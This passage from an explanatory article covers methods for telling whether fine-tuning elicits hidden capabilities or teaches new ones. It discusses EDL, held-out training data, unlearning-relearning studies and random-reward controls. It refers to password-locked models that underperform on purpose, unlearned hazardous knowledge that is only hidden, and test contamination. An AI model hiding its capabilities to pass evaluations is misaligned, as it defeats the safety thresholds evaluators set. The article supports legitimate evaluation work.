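The fast learner's EDL was 3 bits. Suppose the evaluator instead trains the same model on 100 examples at a learning rate so low that its loss stays near 2.0 for the whole first pass, and then repeats the data until the loss reaches 0.2. The sum includes only the first pass, so EDL is now about 100 × (2.0 − 0.2), or 180 bits. The model and its final performance are the same, but it appears to have absorbed 60 times as much information.

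Batch size has a similar effect. Developers usually train on examples in groups, and the code has to send every answer in a group before the model learns from any of them. With batches of 32, the code would send the first 32 answers using the fast learner's starting predictions, so EDL would be at least 58 bits even if that one batch taught it everything. An evaluator has to use very small batches and a well-chosen learning rate to find an elicitation that takes only a few bits. Otherwise, a high EDL may reflect slow training instead of a missing skill.

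Noise can overwhelm a small EDL too. If the loss varies by about 1 bit from one answer to another, the sum over 1,000 training answers varies by about 32 bits from sample to sample. The other term multiplies any error in the test loss by the number of training examples, so an error of 0.01 bits shifts EDL by 10 bits. An evaluator couldn't detect a true EDL of 3 bits in such a run. Training on 5 examples and averaging over 100 runs, with different examples each time, would reduce the sampling error in the sum to about 0.2 bits.

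EDL can be negative, so it can't literally be an amount of stored information. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is never negative if the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test data, and if no update is expected to raise the loss on new data. The model predicts each answer before training on it, so its expected loss on that answer equals its expected loss on new data at that point. If no update is expected to raise that loss, every term in the sum has an expected value at least as large as the expected final loss.

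Real training can break the second condition, for example by continuing until the model memorises its examples. Suppose a model averages 0.7 bits per answer on its first pass through 100 answers, then trains on them so often that it becomes overconfident and its test loss rises to 1.5 bits per answer. EDL is then 70 − 150, or −80 bits. The usual remedy is to keep the version of the model that does best on a separate validation set. In the random-label control, a model that memorises the shuffled answers may also end up with a negative EDL instead of zero.

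### Does EDL overcharge for learning?

Some researchers doubt that the area under a loss curve correctly measures how much a model has stored. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a calculation nearly identical to EDL, except that it subtracts the final model's loss on the training data instead of the test data. The paper calls this a non-rigorous estimate because no procedure turns those bits back into the trained model. To reconstruct the model, the receiver needs the full message, including the part that EDL subtracts.

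They also argue that the original code is longer than necessary. At each step, it encodes the whole gap between the current model and the truth, although the model can learn only a little at a time. In their alternative, the model being compressed generates its own candidate training samples, and a slightly better teacher model selects one. The message records only which sample the teacher selected, so it is short whenever the two models nearly agree. This code is often orders of magnitude shorter than the original. If they are right, 900 bits of EDL could correspond to far fewer bits in the weights, and comparing two EDL values would be safer than relying on the values themselves.

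Their method can't replace EDL in small experiments, because their bound on the length of each message includes a fixed overhead of about 5 bits. That overhead hardly matters for a batch of a million tokens, but elicitation may need fewer bits than that in total.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area above the final loss as a simple estimate of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They had a different purpose, helping developers choose training data, so it is somewhat reassuring that they arrived at almost the same formula. But they also point out that a model can come to contain more structure than the process that generated its data. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. It started with little more than the rules and a learning algorithm, which take up little space, and ended with a large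 network that played at a superhuman level.

So EDL may not measure only what the data supplied. The rules of multiplication fit on a page, but a network may need thousands of examples to work out how to apply them. Much of the EDL would then reflect how hard it was for the network to find the method, and a different learner might need far fewer bits from the same examples. EDL is still useful to an evaluator, who wants to know how much training this particular model needs.

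### What a small number of bits can mean

Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not understanding. A model may predict more accurately because it has grasped a method, memorised a pattern or found a flaw in the test. Like quick learning, a low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because the missing piece may have been small, as in the tic-tac-toe test.

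A change with a small EDL can still be important. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule applies to only a fraction of the questions, its contribution to EDL shrinks in proportion. Suppose 1% of the laboratory problems involve a dangerous pathogen, and learning one fact lowers the loss on those by 2 bits. The average loss then falls by only 0.02 bits, and with 500 training examples the fact can add no more than about 10 bits to EDL, which noise can easily hide. An evaluator worried about a rare skill should therefore measure EDL on the questions that require it.

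No cut-off in bits separates elicited gains from taught ones across all tasks. The large difference in *Bits That Count* holds at comparable performance, but an evaluator with one model and one test has no second result to compare. To interpret 40 bits on the laboratory test, the evaluator would need to calibrate on known cases, as with a data budget, and also keep the batch size and scoring fixed. If a model without the skill needed 2,000 bits and one that was hiding it needed 15, the 40 bits would look like elicitation. If they needed 60 and 30, the evaluator could conclude very little from the 40 bits.

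## What if the training data leave out the skill being tested?

Training a model on the target task leaves open whether the data taught the skill, however an evaluator counts the examples or bits. One way to address this is to train the model on different data that can remove whatever is holding it back, such as an unfamiliar answer format, without supplying the answers. If the model then does better on the target task, it probably had the ability already.

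This control assumes that teaching a model improves its performance only on questions similar to those in the training data. If the model learns a rule that applies to only some questions, as in the case Donoway and colleagues consider, only its answers to those questions improve. Removing an obstacle that affects every question should improve all the answers, as it did when password-locked models trained on one subject also recovered their performance on others.

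### How far to move from the target task

An evaluator can choose training data closer to or further from the target task. The table gives examples from the laboratory case at five distances, starting with the closest.

| Training data | Laboratory case | What a gain can't come from | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items of the same task | Other failed experiments of the same kind | Memorised answers to the test problems | Facts, methods and tricks that the problems share |
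| Altered variants | Similar experiments where a changed detail leads to a different fault | Memorised links between a type of problem and its answer | Facts and methods that both versions need |
| A sibling domain | Failed chemical syntheses | Facts about biology experiments | General troubleshooting methods |
| An unrelated task in the same format | Lists of historical events with one out of order | Troubleshooting methods | Format, willingness to answer, habits such as checking one's work |
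| Format examples alone | Prompts that already name the fault and remedy, which the model copies to the last line | Any skill beyond following the layout | Format and a clearer idea of what the test wants |

New test items can have more in common with the training data than they seem to. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on tasks such as counting the letters in a sequence, with a split where no test answer appeared in training, so a model that correctly answered 43 had never seen 43 as an answer during fine-tuning. Probes scored high on a random split but close to 0% on this one, so they had learned little more than which patterns went with which answers.

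Evaluators can also measure how much leaked test material could have raised scores. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write step-by-step instructions, and scores rose by more than 10 points. When they exposed a seven-billion-parameter model to the web documents behind the test, its score rose by only 3 points, so memorising those documents is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

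Test variants can show whether a model has learned a fact or learned to use it. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini models. The models were generally poor at using newly taught facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state those facts when asked directly. If the laboratory model improves on variants that require several steps of reasoning, the improvement is less likely to come from newly taught facts.

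### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator trains three fresh copies of the laboratory model, each on different data but for the same number of steps, and then tests all three on the original 200 problems.

| Training | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30% |
| Format examples alone | 96 | 48% |
| Sibling domain (chemistry) | 110 | 55% |
| Target task | 140 | 70% |

The format examples contained no troubleshooting, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model to solve 36 more problems. It was probably already finding those answers but putting them in the wrong place, or misunderstanding the request. The chemistry examples used the same format, so the evaluator can subtract 48 from 55 to see what the chemistry added. Those examples contained no biology, so the extra 7 points probably came from biology the model already knew, perhaps because the examples led it to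 work through each procedure before answering.

The first 25 points were therefore probably elicited, if elicitation includes improving the layout of answers the model could already find. The last 15 are ambiguous. The 500 biology solutions may have supplied missing facts or removed an obstacle that the chemistry examples didn't, such as a habit of refusing whenever a problem mentions a pathogen. To help tell which, the evaluator can look at the 30 problems behind those points. If the model had refused most of them before, the training probably removed an obstacle. If most depend on facts stated in the solutions, the training probably taught the model those facts.

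If the developer requires strict safeguards for any model that can solve half the problems, the 25 points put this model over the threshold. But the format examples alone took it only to 48%, so the decision depends on the 7 points from chemistry, or 14 problems. If 30 problems changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, the standard error of the net gain would be about √46, or 6.8 problems. The gain of 14 would then be about two standard errors, which is weak support for an important decision. More problems and repeated training runs would help.

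### How much of a gain is format?

Format accounted for 18 of the 40 points in the invented case, but it can account for much more of a real gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined models that also did better on multiple-choice questions in other subjects after developers trained them on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Grading programs often look for the answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical notation. The original models usually stated their answers in ordinary text, while the trained models used the box much more often.

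Lyu graded the same outputs again with a program that could read an answer in either place. For four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. When other language models read the answers instead, the share was 77%. But on a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The share therefore has to be measured for each model, and regrading stored outputs is an easy way to start because it needs no training.

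Regrading can't help a model that misunderstood the question, so format training is still useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded a model whenever a program could read its final answer, even if the answer was wrong. This alone improved performance on MATH500 by about 29%, though rewarding correct answers worked better.

Other studies control for answer format and measure the differences that remain. *OraclePhys* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on structural mechanics problems. Some of the models had not been trained on the answer format used in the test, and a few scored lower than the untrained model. The researchers then put the same two worked examples in every model's prompt. The untrained model's score barely changed, and the apparent losses disappeared. The models trained on more informative answers kept their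 lead, so format could not explain it.

The timing of a gain is also evidence about its cause. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions and tracked how often the model's answers were readable. The share of readable answers reached 89% by step 5 and about 95% by step 20, but accuracy kept rising. The later gains therefore probably didn't come from better formatting, though they could still have been either elicited or taught.

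### Facts that can't be inferred from one another

The strongest version of this control comes from research on unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of facts and split those facts into a training set T and a test set V. Then they fine-tuned the model on T and tested it on V.

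One dataset consisted of twentieth-century events and their dates. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. If training on the first fact restores the second, the second must still have been in the weights. Other datasets consisted of MMLU questions, split by subject group, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Each test set had 157 questions and each training set had 628.

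They tried three unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One reversed the usual training on the facts, one disrupted the model's internal signals, and one trained it on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They measured the result as follows:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

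For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, so most of the facts had been hidden rather than removed. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model would have recovered about 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 81%.

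A gain is strong evidence of elicitation when the training facts are independent of the test answers, because this rules out the main rival explanation, that the model learned the skill from the training data. With an ordinary training set, more examples make it more likely that the model is learning the skill. Here, no number of training facts can supply the test answers, so an evaluator can train for longer and try many learning rates without having to decide how little training counts as elicitation.

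To check this independence, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Their best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also built a model with hidden knowledge by teaching the birth years to the first half of its layers and training only the second half to suppress them. This model scored 35% on the hidden birth years. Training it on other birth years raised the score to 83%, so the test could detect hidden facts.

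The results for unlearned birthdays were different. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had lost all the birthdays could get much of that by guessing. The researchers suspect that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run are more superficial and easier to remove. An earlier draft reported successful recovery, but its dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays. The result reversed after a reviewer asked about duplicates and the researchers removed them. Small flaws in a supposedly independent dataset can change the conclusion.

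### Which obstacle does the training remove?

Several later studies also found that forgotten facts return after training on other material. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearned models initially scored 0% on the forgotten facts. Retraining on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the rest above 60% in the most striking case. Doshi and Stickland found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) that training on even unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance.

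In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of training data best restores knowledge that a model has unlearned. They made a model forget ten fictional authors, then tested whether further training brought back their full names. Training on questions that asked for the names of different authors did so, while training on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, did little. The unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") and had affected the names less. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names became much harder to recover.

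Training data on a closely related topic may not remove an obstacle that data in the same format would. An evaluator who tries only one kind of training data that leaves out the tested skill could therefore miss an ability the model already has.

Yoon and colleagues also show that such comparisons can mislead when models get different numbers of updates. In an earlier benchmark, training on a related topic recovered more, but each model trained for one pass through its dataset, and the datasets differed in size. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

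Independence also depends on what the model already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models invented facts, such as that Paris's emblem in a novel is a crab. Every place in Europe had the crab and every place in Asia had another animal, but the researchers never told the models this rule. Models could still correctly infer the emblem for Munich, which was missing from the training data, because they knew that Paris and Munich are both in Europe. A correct answer therefore combined prior knowledge of the continent with what the training had taught about emblems.

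Across eleven models and 70 relations, this worked best when a simple probe could read the original relation from the model's internal signals. Models could reliably recall some facts but could not use them to learn the new relation. So a model can fail a held-out test even though it has knowledge that would have helped.

### A flat score does not prove absence

Redwood Research describes a trade-off in how closely the training data match the test. If the two overlap, even a weak model may simply learn the skill. GPT-2, for example, could probably learn to respond to a date. If the two are well separated, an obstacle that affects only the target task may survive the training. In one of Redwood's examples, a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. A model that underperforms on only one of the test tasks may continue to do so, because nothing in the training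 discouraged it.

The same problem arises in tests of whether AI agents learn from experience. *GDPevo* (2026) points out that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, improvement may show only that the agent reused a template. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn, because it had nothing useful to transfer.

Recent unlearning methods make flat scores especially hard to interpret. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on cybersecurity questions, which the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy. An older unlearning method reduced this to 28.7%, but training on other facts brought it back to 54.6%. With their most resistant combination of methods, the same training raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

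They explain the difference using directions in the model's internal signals. Some directions vary a lot between texts and carry information that many facts share. Others vary little and carry details of particular facts. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Older methods mostly change the high-variance directions, so training on a few facts can bring back many others.

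The new method concentrates its changes in the low-variance directions. That may remove the facts, or it may hide each one separately, which Deeb and Roger had warned their test could miss. The 31.6% result is good evidence that training on other facts no longer recovers these ones, but weaker evidence that the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of recovering it, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), still need testing.

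A score can also stay flat because the model is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared unlearned versions of a Llama model and found that some recovered little after retraining because their general behaviour had collapsed. Before concluding that a skill is missing, an evaluator should check that the model still works on ordinary tasks and that the same training can recover a skill known to be hidden in the model.

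Since no single distance avoids the trade-off, it makes sense to report results at several. In the worked example, training on the sibling domain suggests that the model could already solve about 55% of the problems. After training on the target task, it solves 70%. Its earlier ability was probably between these two figures, unless some of it is still hidden.

### Can skills be kept apart?

Skills are harder to separate than facts because they share parts. Checking the controls before blaming the reagents, for example, helps with a failed chemical synthesis as well as a failed bacterial culture. The chemistry examples could have taught the model to do this, in which case some of the 7-point gain came from teaching.

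Deeb and Roger ran into this problem with their cybersecurity questions. Some required finding inputs that would make a short program return a particular value, and practice on one would help with the others. They removed such questions, along with near duplicates, and kept 785 of the 3,260 questions. They say it would be hard to build training and test sets with so little overlap for an ability such as coding. The filtered protein model described earlier had the same problem, since training on non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral ones.

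An evaluator can still reduce the overlap, for example by listing the facts and methods that each test problem needs and choosing training examples that use as few of them as possible. *GDPevo* uses a similar list for the opposite purpose, to make sure that each set of training tasks contains the rules its test tasks will combine. For laboratory troubleshooting, such a list would make it easy to exclude facts about particular enzymes, but very general methods would appear in almost any useful example.

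The evaluator could also measure the overlap by giving the same chemistry training to a model known to lack the skill, as Deeb and Roger did with the random birthdays. If that model's score on the biology problems barely changed, the chemistry examples probably taught little of what the test requires. But this second model would have to understand chemistry and laboratory procedures about as well as the original model while being unable to troubleshoot, and such a model may not exist.

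A more practical step is to remove the explanations from the chemistry examples and leave only the final answers. The model would see which step was faulty but not how to find it. If its biology score still rose to about 55%, the methods in the explanations were probably not needed. If it rose only to 49%, the explanations might have taught the model those methods or just prompted it to reason before answering. Training on worked solutions to an unrelated task could help separate these possibilities, since they would demonstrate step-by-step reasoning without showing how to troubleshoot an experiment.

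## What if the training signal contains no correct answers?

An evaluator can keep the training problems but replace the correct answers with random answers, wrong answers or the model's own. If the model still improves, those answers can't have taught it the right ones. Unless the problems contain useful facts, the gain must come from learning the format or from knowledge or skills the model already had.

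The clearest case is reinforcement learning with random rewards, where a coin toss decides whether each of the model's answers earns a reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Training would run in exactly the same way with a different answer key. The proof holds only if nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

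### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH500, where it had scored 49.4% before training. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem (here 16), then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The runs differed only in the rule for giving rewards.

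| An answer earns a reward if | Gain (points) | Final score | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 | 78.5% | 100% |
| It matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% | 93% |
| It matches that answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% | 83% |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% | 74% |
| It puts something in the answer box | 13.8 | 63.2% | 47% |

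Some of these signals contain more information than others. The most common answer, for example, is often correct. Shao and colleagues suggest that even rewarding wrong answers helped, partly because many were close to correct, so the model earned rewards for mostly sound reasoning. But rewards assigned by coin toss, which contained no information, produced a larger gain than rewards for using the answer box. The size of a gain is therefore a poor guide to how much the model could have learned from the signal.

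Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model could not run it. About 61% of those answers were correct, a much higher rate than for answers in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

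A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. A sentence with no mathematics can't have taught the model to solve those problems. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so prompting models to use Python helped only those that were good at it.

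### Skill or memory?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's pretraining data included the MATH500 test. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

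They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on a 2025 mathematics competition written after the model's training data cutoff, where signals other than correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

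Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. As they trained the Qwen model with wrong rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. They also found neurons in its middle layers that they could adjust to strengthen or suppress the effect. On LiveMathBench the gain was small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think this gain may come from better formatting and latent ability rather than memory. Evaluators could also compare which problems improve under each reward signal, as well as how many.

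Even if the whole gain came from memory, the model learned the answers in pretraining, not from the fine-tuning. But it would then be a mistake to report the gain as mathematical skill. A model that had memorised the answers to the laboratory test might be no help with a new failed experiment. To find out which ability the training brought out, an evaluator needs problems that the model can't have seen.

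### Why would a coin toss help?

Contamination of the test doesn't explain why random rewards would bring out memorised answers. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and on average the two effects cancel.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a token. With their settings, the limit is 20% above the old probability. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its limit at 2.4%, but the limit for a token at 85% is 102%, which it can never reach. They argue that this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, although some runs improved by chance.

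Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. They also reported gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on another model's output, and concluded that contamination could not explain the effect. But they say both this model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH500, which makes the model a weak counterexample.

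Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If c of 16 answers are correct, the expected damage in their formula is c(16 − c)/16. This is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula alone can't explain why weak models do worse. They add that, for strong models, more of the damage comes from withholding rewards from correct answers than from rewarding wrong ones. But "damage" here means the loss compared with correct rewards. On average, random rewards don't push any model towards correct answers, so a smaller loss doesn't explain why scores rise.

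Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that GRPO is biased. On a simple choice problem with no language model, it drifted towards options that were already likely, while a more basic algorithm did not.

Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that contamination is not the only explanation. They generated new arithmetic problems and trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. At the end of main pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct rewards then raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. After a little more pretraining on more specialised data, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. That average depended on four of the eight runs. Across the twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of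 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

In another experiment, two versions of the model trained on exactly the same answers and coin tosses. The later version gained 13.7 points with one set of answers and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6, so the difference must come from the models. A further experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction was apparently enough for some runs to improve, even with no problem to solve.

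The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the dispute open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since an algorithm that favours likely behaviour could bring out memorised answers in one model and a useful habit in another.

### Starting from a better prompt

A low starting score makes any training look more effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in some cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

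In Shao and colleagues' own tests, the untrained Qwen model's score depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 63.2% with one from another research group and 68.8% with a paragraph of Latin placeholder text, though they note that not every irrelevant prompt helped. Measured from 68.8%, random rewards added 2.0 points and correct rewards added 9.7. Random rewards therefore reproduced 21% of the gain from correct rewards, compared with 74% when measured from the default-prompt score.

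This is a serious objection to using random rewards to improve models, but it strengthens the case that the gain was elicited. If a prompt alone can bring the model within 2 points of its score after training, the model could already solve most of those problems. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### What the remaining 7.7 points measure

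Correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards 21.4, a difference of 7.7. Unlike the 74% share, this difference doesn't depend on the starting score, which cancels out in the subtraction. It measures how much more the score improved, with this training method, because the rewards identified correct answers.

It would be easy to call the 7.7 points the taught gain, but a correct signal may also be better at eliciting what the model already has. If we count format learning as elicited, then

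difference = taught gain + (elicited gain with correct signal − elicited gain with empty signal)

The result is consistent with the model learning nothing new, if correct rewards elicited 7.7 points more than random ones. It is also consistent with a taught gain of 12 points, if correct rewards elicited 4.3 points less than random ones. The second case is possible because the two signals changed the model in different ways. The model came to use code in nearly every answer when trained with random rewards, but with correct rewards its use of code rose and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words.

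Password-locked models show how large the error could be. Rewards for correct answers recovered most of their hidden programming skill. Rewards assigned by coin toss would probably recover much less, because they would not favour good programs over bad ones. The difference would then be large even though the models already had the skill and the training taught them nothing. The OLMo-2 result at the end of pretraining is harder to classify. The difference was about 75 points, but the rewards only marked answers as right or wrong and never showed the model a solution. Mao and colleagues think the model already had the relevant knowledge and skills but had not yet combined them.

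### Empty signals for supervised fine-tuning

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with such rewards as a diagnostic control. Evaluators who fine-tune on demonstrations need an equivalent and could shuffle the answers, as in the random-label control for EDL. In the laboratory case, each of the 500 training problems would get another problem's final answer, so the model could learn little beyond the format.

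The evaluator would have to leave out the worked solutions, because they can teach facts even when paired with the wrong problem. The comparison run should then use correct final answers without solutions, so that the two runs differ only in whether the answers match the problems.

Training on shuffled answers is harsher than training with random rewards, since it trains the model to give wrong answers and ignore the question. Mao and colleagues tried a milder version, supervised fine-tuning with the numbers masked. It worked best on later versions of OLMo-2, while ordinary fine-tuning was already effective on earlier ones. This resembles the pattern they found with random and correct rewards.

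Another option is to train a fresh copy of the model on answers that the model itself wrote before training. Those answers contain no outside information unless someone uses the answer key to choose among them. Choosing the most common answer to each problem doesn't require the key, but it can help or hurt. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, the most common answer will usually be right, and training on it could make the model reliable. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training will reinforce the mistake. Wang and Heckel warn that this method can fail when a model isn't at least minimally competent at the task.

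The evaluator could also fine-tune the stronger model on answers from a weaker one, which slightly improved some password-locked models. These answers may contain knowledge that the stronger model lacks, so the total gain is weak evidence of elicitation. Newly solved problems that the weaker model gets wrong are better evidence, because copying its answers would not explain them.

### When the control misleads

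Training on wrong answers can damage a model, and the damage can hide an ability that the training would otherwise bring out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on model-generated wrong answers. Its average rewards were 149% higher than with clean data, because the training rewarded reasoning it already tended to produce, but its reasoning became shorter and its accuracy fell. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding every incorrect answer and no correct ones quickly destroyed the model's performance on the new arithmetic problems. So a falling score after such training is not evidence that the model lacked the skill.

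A nearly flat score can also mislead an evaluator. It might have misled one who tried only random rewards on OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining.

Lucky runs cause the opposite error. If an evaluator trains eight copies of a model with random rewards and reports the one with the best test score, they have used the test's answer key to choose the run. The evaluator should fix the number of runs and training steps in advance.

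## What does the same training do for a weaker or earlier model?

The last two controls changed what the model trains on. An evaluator can also train a different model, one that probably lacks the skill, on the same examples for the same number of steps. If it gains as much as the stronger model, the gain is probably teaching or format learning. If only the stronger model gains, the examples weren't enough, and something the stronger model already had must have mattered.

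The comparison model can be smaller, older or only partly trained. A smaller model from the same family was usually trained on similar data but learned less from it. An older model of the same size may have been trained on quite different data. An earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) is the cleanest comparison because it differs from the finished model only in the amount of training. However, many developers don't release their checkpoints.

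### The stronger model's extra gain

In the laboratory case, fine-tuning on 500 solved problems raised the model's score from 30% to 70%. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes a smaller model on the same problems, and its score rises from 10% to 25%. Then

excess gain = (70 − 30) − (25 − 10) = 25 points

Economists use this calculation, called difference-in-differences, to compare places where a policy changed with places where it didn't. Here both models get the training, but they differ in what they knew beforehand. The smaller model's 15-point gain is an estimate of what the examples do for a model without the skill, including any format learning. The other 25 points of the stronger model's gain, or 62.5% of it, depended on something the smaller model lacked. If we treat the four scores as independent samples of 200 problems, the standard error of that 25-point difference is about 6 points,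 so luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it.

But the subtraction assumes that going from 10% to 25% is as much progress as going from 30% to 45%. A common alternative is to measure progress in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. On that scale the stronger model gains 1.69 and the smaller one 1.10, so the excess is only about 35% of the stronger model's gain. Two other scales are also easy to justify. The last column of the table is the stronger model's final score minus the smaller model's gain, an estimate of what the stronger model could have done without being taught.

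| Scale | Stronger model's gain | Smaller model's gain | Excess, as a share of the stronger model's gain | Estimated score without teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 15 | 62.5% | 55% |
| Log-odds | 1.69 | 1.10 | 35% | 44% |
| Share of failures removed | 57% | 17% | 71% | 64% |
| Increase relative to starting score | 133% | 150% | None | 28% |

If the developer requires strict safeguards for any model that can solve half the problems, the choice of scale determines whether this model needs them. With the same four scores, the model is above the threshold if the calculation uses percentage points and below it if the calculation uses log-odds.

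The evaluator therefore has to justify the choice of scale, ideally by explaining how the training works. If training improves a general ability and the problems are about equally hard, a standard psychometric model implies that the same improvement adds the same amount to any model's log-odds. If the example solutions state facts that let any model solve a sixth of the problems, training removes a sixth of each model's failures, and the third row is the right one. Percentage points fit best when the examples let both models solve a particular group of problems that neither could solve before. An evaluator who can't choose between these explanations should report the result on more than one scale. In any case, the evaluator should name the main scale before seeing the scores.

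The problem also arises with real scores. Wang and Heckel trained models on a clinical diagnosis test, rewarding agreement among each model's own answers. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and the larger MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. The smaller model gained more in percentage points (20.4 against 16.6) but slightly less in log-odds (0.96 against 1.00).

### When the older models gain more

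A low starting score can also come from unfamiliarity with the test, in which case the comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

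The researchers then gave every model the same training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared. They ended up half a point behind on MMLU, and the two groups were about half a point apart on GSM8K. Neither difference was statistically significant. The older models caught up by gaining much more from the training, often after starting at the level of random guessing.

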